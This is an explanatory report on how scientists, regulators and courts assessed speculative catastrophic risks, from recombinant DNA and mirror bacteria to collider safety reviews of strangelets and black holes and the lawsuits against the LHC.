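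The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that can infect mice at tiny doses. In a P4 laboratory, researchers led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at the NIH put polyoma DNA into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. In results published in 1979, mice that received the living bacteria did not become infected. A few other preparations, such as purified DNA, did infect mice when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself. Putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it safer to handle, the opposite of what Berg and Pollack had feared in 1971.

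The NIH eased the guidelines from January 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Critics reasonably objected that most of the evidence came from one feeble strain, while researchers were starting to use other organisms, and that the Falmouth specialists had considered epidemics more closely than harm to individual laboratory workers. Laboratories around the world have now done recombinant DNA experiments for half a century without causing any known epidemic. This record is evidence of safety because researchers repeated the experiments many times and an outbreak would have left plenty of people to report it.

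The danger was therefore much smaller than the scientists of 1974 had feared. Their pause still looks reasonable given what they knew, but they resumed work under rules based on guesswork and only then did the experiments that showed how strict the rules should have been. The rules have outlasted the fear, but in August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes "red tape for low-risk research".

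### The warning about mirror life

George Church, who told the Crimson that he had taken part in recombinant DNA research "from day one", was one of 38 scientists who published a new warning about mirror life in December 2024. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the reverse, but none exists. If someone made a mirror bacterium and it escaped, immune systems might fail to respond to it, because they recognise invaders partly by molecular shape. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could then spread through soil, water, plants and animals, and no one could treat every organism exposed to it.

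In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues said they could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The article appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Most of the scientists had at first doubted that mirror bacteria posed major risks, and some had wanted to create the bacteria. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the work, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

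Self-interest does not easily explain why scientists working toward mirror life argued against creating it. They could still be wrong, and they asked others to look for mistakes and to share any evidence that mirror life would be safe.

The scientists at Asilomar in 1975 allowed most work to resume behind suitable barriers, but Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create a mirror organism, even a bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They advised against relying on containment because laboratories have accidents and because, once such a bacterium existed, somebody else could remove its safeguards fairly easily. They asked funders not to support efforts to create mirror organisms and governments to consider laws against them. They also recommended controls on some of the last steps before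 a complete organism, but no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting medicines.

Scientists also have little to lose by waiting. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, puts the creation of mirror life perhaps ten to 30 years away, so a halt today interrupts very little. Adamala and colleagues argue that people could obtain most of the foreseeable benefits in other ways. Immunologists can also learn much in the meantime by studying how the body reacts to single mirror molecules, which doesn't require anyone to make something that reproduces.

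### Doubts about the warning

The article's co-authors were heavily involved in the effort that followed. Eleven of them advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports discussion of the risks. At the fund's request, the National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington in September 2025. John Glass, another co-author, had said that year that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Workshop participants agreed much less about how strong the evidence was.

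The National Academies' proceedings *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) record the views of individual speakers rather than a consensus. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking. Andrew Ellington said that opinions varied widely on how immune systems would respond. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, thought natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

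Adams and Lynn Rothschild also raised a selection effect. Biologists base their expectations about survival on living organisms, all of which descend from successful ancestors, but the fossil record is full of species that died out. A newly made organism with no history in the wild might well die out too. Davis had given Chargaff a similar answer, and his side turned out to be right about K-12.

But the K-12 case became convincing only after people had fed the bacteria to volunteers and injected them into mice. Nobody can run those tests on a mirror bacterium without first making one. The sceptics have shown that the estimate of danger is uncertain, which Adamala and colleagues admit, but they have not shown that the danger is low. Their doubts matter more for deciding where research should stop. If regulators stop it too early, they could block useful medicines to prevent an organism that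 might never have survived. James Smith of the Dialogues Fund wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would halt and weigh the evidence, and James Wagstaff called for a research programme to narrow the disagreement among experts. Both proposals would make the waiting useful, whereas little of the 1974 moratorium was.

### What governments have decided so far

The firmest decision on mirror life so far is a U.S. funding ban. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful. According to a footnote to the definition, this "includes creation of mirror organisms". An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five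 years.

Most of the argument about the policy has concerned research on ordinary germs. The American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of such research, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. It also reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban on mirror life is right at this stage. Because the rule on mirror organisms is part of this disputed policy, it could be lost if a later government withdraws the policy over its effect on tuberculosis research.

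The policy also has the same gap as the NIH guidelines of 1976: it controls only federal money. A university that receives federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but an institution with no such grants is "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. 虎嗅网 reported that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life.

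Mirror life could cross any border, so one country's funding rule cannot fully protect anyone. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) see a rare chance to prevent a global threat from emerging. Relman also signed the warning in *Science*, so their argument is further advocacy from the same group, not an independent view. The UN board can only advise, and a privately funded laboratory could still try to make a mirror organism without breaking the American rule.

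## The safety reviews of particle colliders

Physicists reviewed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth only when the machines were being built or were almost ready to start, whereas biologists warned about mirror life while it was still perhaps decades away. A collider accelerates beams of particles and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. Two machines led to formal safety reviews. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, started in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started in September 2008. Three months before the LHC started, two physicists closed a gap in the argument for its safety.

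### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

Ordinary matter consists of two light quarks, up and down. Some theorists think that matter containing many of the heavier strange quarks could be more stable, and they call a small lump of it a strangelet. Nobody has seen one. A strangelet with a positive charge would gather electrons and behave like an odd atom. A stable one with a negative charge would attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that such a strangelet could turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

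Vacuum decay would be even worse. The vacuum, the state of empty space, may not have the lowest possible energy. If it doesn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy state. The bubble would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The LHC's critics worried most about black holes. Two colliding protons have about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, but in a far smaller space. Under the ordinary theory of gravity, that energy is far too little to make a black hole. It might be enough if space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed, because gravity could then be much stronger at very short distances. Nearly all physicists expect such a tiny black hole to vanish at once by giving off particles, a process called Hawking radiation. The critics feared that one might instead survive, settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow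 the planet.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Reviewers of both machines pointed out that nature already does these experiments. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can provide, and they constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, give the numbers for the LHC:

1. The LHC was designed to collide protons with 7 TeV of energy each (a TeV is a million MeV). A cosmic-ray proton hitting a proton at rest needs about 100,000 TeV to produce an equally violent collision, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward.
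2. Cosmic rays with at least that much energy hit the Earth about 250,000 times a second, which makes more than 3 × 10²² hits since the planet formed.
3. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. Nature has therefore carried out the LHC's whole programme on Earth about 100,000 times.
4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so nature has carried out the programme there about a billion times.
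5. The Earth and the Sun still exist, so the collisions must be harmless.

The first step is flawed because cosmic rays and colliders can create particles moving at very different speeds. If most of a cosmic ray's energy carries the debris forward, whatever the collision creates moves at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams with equal energy meet head-on, so a new particle can emerge almost at rest, and anything slower than 11 kilometres per second cannot escape the Earth's gravity. A fast black hole with no electric charge would hit only about one particle on its way through the planet and then fly off into space. The Earth's survival is therefore not evidence that a slow one would be harmless.

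The flaw does not affect the argument about vacuum decay, since a bubble would expand however fast it was moving when it formed.

### The two reviews of 1999

Concern about RHIC grew after *Scientific American* published an exchange of letters in July 1999. A reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether the machine could make black holes. The theorist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but brought up strangelets as a more serious possibility, though still "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that his reply, meant to calm the fear of black holes, seems to have started the fear of strangelets.

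Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists to examine the danger: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak to make a black hole. They listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. They considered all four unlikely, especially the last two. A strangelet is a cold, delicate object and RHIC's collisions are extremely hot, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A deliberately generous estimate gave one negative strangelet of a typical size in 10⁴⁶ collisions, whereas RHIC would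 produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

The RHIC reviewers also used the Moon as evidence, because it has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays. About 10²² cosmic-ray iron nuclei have struck lunar iron with at least RHIC's energy, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. The reviewers saw no reason to delay the collider.

A September 1999 paper by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, of CERN's theory division, contains the earliest clear statement of the speed problem in these reviews. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably break apart against other nuclei before it could stop. One made at RHIC might be slow enough to survive. In that case, the Moon's survival would be weak evidence that RHIC was safe.

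Dar and colleagues looked for a natural process that would make slow strangelets, and found one in space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally collide head-on. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. A strangelet that consumed its star would release energy like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this, they calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below one in 10¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's planned collision rate, that meant a risk of at most two in a billion per year.

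Jaffe and colleagues thought that the assumptions behind the speed problem had no physical basis, but they accepted that if those assumptions were true, the Moon would be useless as evidence. They also reported a weakness in the argument meant to solve this problem, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before the gas around it formed a star. Each of the natural experiments could therefore fail as evidence in a known way, and the Brookhaven physicists said their case rested mainly on theory.

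The reasoning improved because two groups worked on the problem. But physicists at CERN had now described the speed problem in print, nine years before CERN dealt with it fully for black holes.

### Kent's criticism of the "comfortable margin"

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected more to the reviewers' standard of safety than to their physics. The first version of the Brookhaven report gave several upper limits on the risk of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life, depending on the assumptions. The weakest limit was about one in 10,000, which the reviewers said still left "a comfortable margin of error". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) replied that nobody sane would try to reassure the public with a one in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth.

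In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how four able physicists could have made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the report's most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero, so its survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC's risk were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have survived with probability e^(−1), or about 37%. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is compatible with a small risk.

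Kent found a similar error in the paper by Dar and colleagues, who wrote that their limit on the risk, two in a billion per year, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over that time, a risk at that limit would add up to about one expected disaster, so the limit allowed a high chance of destroying the Earth.

Multiplying their limit for ten years by the number of people alive gives the expected number of deaths it allows:

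2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. De Rújula, whom Kent describes as the leader of CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the probability by the number of lives in this way was "absurd". The figure of 120 is the lowest limit on expected deaths that the astronomical evidence could guarantee on its own, and the true risk may well have been zero.

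Kent based an acceptable limit on the British rules on radioactive waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. For an accident that would kill everyone, the same standard allows a yearly risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵. If future generations count too, the limit falls to 10⁻²², based on Kent's rough estimate of 10¹⁷ lost lives. People at both laboratories had discussed a looser "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die naturally.

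Kent's exact thresholds are debatable, and no observation of the Moon or the stars is likely to establish a figure like 10⁻²². The complaint about procedure is stronger. Nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk before the reviews, so the physicists judged their own results by standards they improvised during the reviews.

The criticism changed the Brookhaven report. The revised version has tighter limits, no mention of a comfortable margin, and a statement that its authors "do not attempt to decide" what risk is acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original, and knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version. Kent's paper also contained an error, which doubled the report's weakest limit and stayed in print until Johnson queried it in 2015.

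### The selection effect and vacuum decay

To assess the risk of vacuum decay, the Brookhaven physicists relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who estimated that the effects of about 10⁴⁷ cosmic-ray collisions comparable to RHIC's would have reached the Earth by now. Since none had destroyed the vacuum, the risk from RHIC seemed to be at most about one in 10²⁶, even if one counted only the rarer collisions between very heavy nuclei.

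But nobody could observe vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive at the speed of light and kill any observer at once. To get around this selection effect, Tegmark and Bostrom started from their limit of about one natural disaster per billion years, which they based on how late the Earth formed. They combined it with the Brookhaven report's claim that cosmic rays would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing the limit by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of at most 10⁻¹² per year, or one in a trillion.

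Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the reasoning was wrong. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after the planets form, an early planet and a late one are equally likely to last long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence of the rate. Kent also noted that on the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, naturally occurring disasters might be only ten times as frequent as those from accelerators, not 1,000 times. Even a risk of 10⁻¹² per year would be about 1,000 times the standard Kent had derived from the rules on radioactive waste.

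The first objection works for strangelets and black holes, which would have to reach a planet that already exists. It seems to fail for vacuum decay, which would also destroy regions where planets had not yet formed. Tegmark and Bostrom needed their method most for vacuum decay, since astronomers already have evidence about strangelets and black holes from seeing that other planets and old stars have not collapsed. For vacuum decay, cosmic-ray collisions also outnumber RHIC's by far more than 1,000 to one. So their correction is probably sound for vacuum decay, but the single figure of 10⁻¹² for all accelerator disasters is not.

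### The 2003 study and the return of black holes

In 1999, the Brookhaven physicists treated black holes as the easiest danger to dismiss. They wrote that, even for more powerful machines, gravity of the necessary strength was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. But Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, credits a 2002 paper by the string theorist Steven Giddings with showing that extra dimensions might allow the LHC to make black holes. RHIC was probably still too weak to do so. The 1999 arithmetic was correct, but the theory behind it might have been incomplete, as it was when Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth.

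CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, set up a new panel, which wrote the 14-page *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Only one of the six members worked at CERN, and the others came from institutes in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany. The panel accepted that the LHC might produce black holes but concluded that these would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation.

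There are good reasons to believe that such black holes would evaporate. Physicists have derived Hawking radiation in several ways. There is also a simpler argument from quantum mechanics, that anything made from two colliding quarks can turn back into the same kinds of particles. By that reasoning, a black hole at the LHC should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody had directly observed Hawking radiation, and a few physicists had suggested that it might depend on unknown details of gravity at the smallest scales. If black holes did not evaporate, there had to be another reason to think they were safe. The obvious one was the cosmic-ray argument, but it had the problem of speed.

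It is unclear who first applied the speed problem to black holes. Cartlidge writes only that "it had been suggested". Ellis and colleagues say that physicists examined the problem in detail only after the 2003 report. The detailed work appeared in June 2008.

### How Giddings and Mangano closed the gap

In 2007 CERN's management formed the LHC Safety Assessment Group to update the 2003 study. One member, the CERN theorist Michelangelo Mangano, worked on the black hole problem with Giddings. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking radiation does not happen.

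Giddings and Mangano first separated charged black holes from neutral ones. Most black holes at the LHC would start with a charge, because quarks are charged. Electric forces slow charged objects, so the Earth would stop charged cosmic-ray black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. The old argument therefore works for charged black holes. A black hole could lose its charge by creating pairs of particles nearby, but the physics of this process is very similar to that of Hawking radiation. A lasting neutral black hole would therefore require pair creation to work and Hawking radiation to fail. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they couldn't strictly rule it out.

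Physicists reviewing the LHC's safety acknowledged that neither the Earth nor the Sun could stop fast, neutral black holes, so they looked at white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, which pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole of the kind the LHC might make. The black hole would then grow inside it, and astronomers would notice white dwarfs disappearing.

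The argument depends on the distance at which extra dimensions begin to strengthen gravity:

- If this distance is below about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it did any harm.
- If the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs much faster than their known ages of a billion years or more allow.

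The two ranges overlap, so at every distance the black hole either grows too slowly to matter or cannot exist. Giddings and Mangano reached this result by assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star.

Unlike the earlier argument from the Earth's survival, this one has almost no selection effect, because people would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs had vanished. But it relies on a good deal of astrophysics. Mangano goes through the main assumptions in *Black Holes at the LHC*, slides from a later talk. Strong magnetic fields around a star could reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they hit it, so the argument can use only white dwarfs with weak enough fields, and there are several. If the highest-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, not protons, each proton or neutron would carry less energy and fewer black holes would form.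 Even in the worst case the two physicists considered, at least 10% were protons, which was enough for the argument to hold. Radiation from falling matter might also push other matter away and slow the black hole's growth inside the star. This would have undermined the argument, but they calculated that a white dwarf is too opaque for it to happen.

Neutron stars, which are far denser than white dwarfs, provided a second test. They stop black holes easily, but most have magnetic fields that block the necessary cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays could strike the companion and make black holes there, some of which would fly into the neutron star. The two tests are not fully independent because they share some assumptions about cosmic rays, but a mistake about the interior of white dwarfs would not affect the neutron star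 test.

The evidence for safety improved between 2003 and 2008. In 2003 the case depended on a theoretical prediction that nobody had directly tested, but by 2008 it would hold even if that prediction was false. Giddings and Mangano also described the weakness in the earlier argument when they published their correction, so other physicists could check both.

### The Scientific Policy Committee and Plaga's objection

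Ellis and colleagues, who made up the safety group, used this work to conclude that black holes from the LHC presented "no conceivable danger". They also updated the case on strangelets with eight years of results from RHIC. Collisions there fit the model of a hot furnace, and copper nuclei behaved much like gold nuclei, which supported using iron on the Moon as a stand-in for heavier nuclei. The group said the first thousand or so collisions of heavy nuclei at the LHC would show whether the furnace model still held. CERN reported in 2011 that early data had confirmed the model's key ingredients.

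The president of CERN's Council, through which the member states govern CERN, then asked for an independent opinion. The Scientific Policy Committee, made up of scientists from outside CERN, chose a panel of five that included Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel prizewinner, and Peter Braun-Munzinger, whose earlier calculations on strangelets the Brookhaven physicists had cited. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed the safety group's conclusions in full. The four-page report describes no new calculation by the panel, so it is hard to tell how far the members tested the group's argument and how far they deferred to it.

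The reviewers read the safety case carefully and noticed its limits. They wrote that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to a much more powerful collider. The neutron star argument could reach higher energies but depended on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that still needed confirmation.

The committee and the Council endorsed the safety review on 20 June 2008. According to Physics World, CERN expected to put the first beams into the machine in August. The Council had the power to refuse, but its members had by then paid for a €6.3 billion collider. If Giddings and Mangano had found that the evidence from white dwarfs was inconclusive, the Council would have had about two months to decide what to do.

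That summer another physicist, Rainer Plaga, proposed a way around the argument. He suggested that the black holes might be metastable, lasting for a while before vanishing. One that settled in the Earth might give off dangerous amounts of radiation as it swallowed matter, even though white dwarfs still looked normal. Giddings and Mangano replied in a second paper. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* reports that they showed Plaga's conclusions to be inconsistent and that their original work had already covered black holes of this type. Johnson notes that they published the reply in the days before start-up and answered only some of Plaga's arguments.

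The lack of a reply to Plaga's argument does not make it a good one, and Johnson, a lawyer, was not judging the physics. But in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, written in 2000, Kent had suggested that CERN's American counterpart arrange a contrarian team, much like the red team that Ord and colleagues recommend. Plaga was doing that team's work uninvited. Such a team could have raised Plaga's objection years earlier, when nobody was waiting to switch on the machine.

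### How likely the LHC argument was to be wrong

Ord and colleagues used the LHC as their main example of argument error. The safety group said there was no danger but gave no probability of disaster, which leaves open how much confidence its argument deserves.

The argument is better protected than most because a flaw in it would matter only if several unlikely things were all true. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that extra dimensions put black holes within the LHC's reach, a one in 10,000 chance that the black holes do not decay, and a one in 100 chance that they then become neutral anyway. Suppose also that there is a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument from the stars, and that any such flaw means disaster. Multiplying these gives a one in a trillion chance of disaster. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the layers together give far more protection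 than any single layer could.

Even this result is above Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and the layers may not be independent. If physicists are badly wrong about how black holes decay, they may also be wrong about how black holes grow inside a star. Giddings and Mangano reduced this problem by relying on how matter behaves well outside the black hole, where the physics is familiar.

In the slides, Mangano criticised this kind of analysis, including the paper by Ord and colleagues among examples of academics using the black hole case as a "playground". Mangano also called proposals for reducing the risk from particle physics experiments "if not just useless, irresponsible".

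### How independent the reviewers were

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | None of four at Brookhaven |
| Dar and colleagues, 1999 | Apparently CERN | All three at CERN, one also in Israel |
| Blaizot and colleagues, 2003 | CERN's director-general | One of six at CERN |
| Ellis and colleagues, 2008 | CERN's management | Four of five at CERN |
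| CERN Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | The committee, at the request of the Council's president | None of five at CERN |

None of the four Brookhaven reviewers worked for the laboratory, but in a 2005 *Science* review of a book on catastrophic risk, Kenneth Foster wrote that all of them had professional interests in seeing the experiments go ahead and called their appointment "ethically dubious". Dar and colleagues' connection to CERN created conflicting interests. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, its competitor. But CERN planned similar collisions at the LHC, so a finding that RHIC was dangerous would have threatened CERN's own programme.

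The 2008 group was formally the least independent. Its four CERN members were theorists who did not run the experiments, but their employer was about to start the collider. Mangano had also co-written the paper that the group relied on for its conclusions about stable black holes, so he was helping to review his own work.

CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, defended the process by citing the later checks: a policy committee of outsiders, a Council representing 20 member states, and peer review of the safety group's work. The calculation needed expertise in gravity, cosmic rays and dense stars, which limited the number of qualified outsiders, but CERN could have found enough of them to write the main report. Giddings worked at the University of California, and three physicists in Germany, Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker, carried out their own analysis and reached similar conclusions.

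Independence alone would not have been enough, though. The 2003 panel had only one CERN employee, yet it relied on the argument that black holes would evaporate. Five years later, a CERN theorist and an outside expert who had helped to raise the question of black holes worked out a detailed safety argument that did not depend on evaporation. They had the time and knowledge to do the calculation, and they were willing to assume that the argument their colleagues favoured was wrong.

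The long list of endorsements on CERN's website is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Anonymous referees for *Physical Review D* checked the paper by Giddings and Mangano, which is a real test, but many of the other endorsements are short statements from famous scientists. The astrophysicist Edward Kolb, for example, wrote that cosmic rays "have not produced a black hole that has swallowed up the moon". This version of the cosmic-ray argument fails for neutral black holes, and CERN explains on the same page why it needed a better one.

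Ellis told Cartlidge in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", but that the public had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. The 2008 repair shows that people who expect a certain answer can still do rigorous work. But someone outside physics has little reason to trust a review if one of the people who wrote it says it could have ended only one way.

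CERN published the technical papers and a plain-language summary, and released the report in German and French as well as English. Frightened people still telephoned the laboratory in tears, asking researchers not to switch on the LHC. Citizens of the member states could in theory complain to their governments, which sat on the CERN Council. People in most other countries had no such representative, and several of the LHC's opponents went to court instead.

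Physicists have begun to study the safety of the next collider earlier. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) addresses the question that the policy committee had left open, for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and looked for other natural processes that might already have produced them. They ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge, which had also been the easier case at the LHC. Nobody has built the collider yet, so its designers can still respond to whatever physicists find about neutral black holes.

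## Courts and outside boards as judges of collider risk

From 2008, opponents of the LHC brought cases in the United States, Switzerland and Germany, and at the European Court of Human Rights. None of the cases led to an order to stop or limit the machine, and most of the judges never considered whether it was dangerous.

### The lawsuit in Hawaii

Walter Wagner, whose letter about RHIC had helped to start the alarm in 1999, and Luis Sancho, a self-described researcher in "Time Theory", sued in Hawaii on 21 March 2008 without a lawyer. They alleged that the LHC might destroy the Earth by making strangelets, a black hole or magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. They sued CERN, as well as the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had both helped to pay for the collider. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency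 to publish a study of the likely effects before any "major Federal action" that could significantly affect the environment, and nobody had written one for the LHC.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case on 26 September, 16 days after the LHC started. She considered only whether the American contribution was large enough to make the project a major federal action. The agencies had paid $531 million of a construction cost they put at $5.84 billion, or about 9%, and an earlier court had found a 10% share too small. The United States also had no vote on CERN's Council. Gillmor concluded that she had no jurisdiction and did not rule on the risk. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but belonged in the political process. That process offered Wagner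 and Sancho little help, since Congress had already paid for most of the American share and had no vote at CERN.

The government's lawyers made other arguments that Gillmor did not need to rule on, and these were poorly suited to a danger to the whole planet. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a personal injury that the court could remedy. According to the law-review editor Ashley Tan, the government argued that Sancho had no such injury because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. It also argued that the suit was too late, because any duty to study the effects had arisen in 1997 or 1998. Physicists did not suggest that the LHC might make black holes until several years later.

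The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* on 24 August 2010. The three judges held that Wagner lacked standing because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They added that if the Earth were destroyed, the missing environmental study would not be the cause, and that a ruling could not bind CERN, which nobody had properly served with the lawsuit. Calling the fear speculative is a judgement about risk, but the three-page ruling does not discuss physics.

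Three physicists submitted a brief to the Hawaii court. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had helped write Brookhaven's safety review. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a second brief for them on appeal, the physicists complained in it that the plaintiffs had misread the first as support. They also asked the judges to dismiss the case for lack of standing.

### The European cases

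CERN's treaties with its host countries, Switzerland and France, make it immune from lawsuits there and keep its documents out of the courts' reach. It must provide a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration, but it can choose the form. *The Black Hole Case* reports that no opponent of the collider seems to have tried such a procedure. A German woman living in Zurich sued CERN there in June 2008, but CERN was immune. Other opponents sued member states instead.

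A group including the German biochemist Otto Rössler applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 26 August 2008, according to Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN In Violation Of Human Rights*. They argued that the risk analysis for CERN's collider had not followed standard rules and asked for an emergency order before the start-up on 10 September. The court refused the order three days later by email, without giving reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court still had to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life, but a ruling made after the first collisions could not protect anyone from them.

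The woman in Zurich also went to the German courts. She asked them to order her government to use its position at CERN to limit the collider to energies that other machines had already reached. A court in Cologne refused two days before the start-up, and a higher court in Münster rejected her appeal that autumn. She then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose decision of 18 February 2010 was the fullest answer any court gave (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

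The constitutional judges agreed to consider her complaint before the main case ended, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before any final judgment. They also held that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and that current science must "practically exclude" a disaster of apocalyptic size. If experts are discussing an understandable way for such a disaster to happen, or cannot fully rule one out, a government taking part in the project must withdraw. CERN might have had trouble meeting this demanding standard in 2003, when its safety case on black holes depended on an untested prediction.

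The judges dismissed the woman's complaint because she had not shown that there was a danger that needed to be ruled out. They said that a warning must be coherent, address the evidence against it at a professional level, and describe a causal chain that others can check. Her warning relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out. The size of the feared disaster could not make up for this. The judges also held that courts cannot settle a scientific controversy. The government has to weigh the scientific opinions, and a court checks only that it has done so responsibly.

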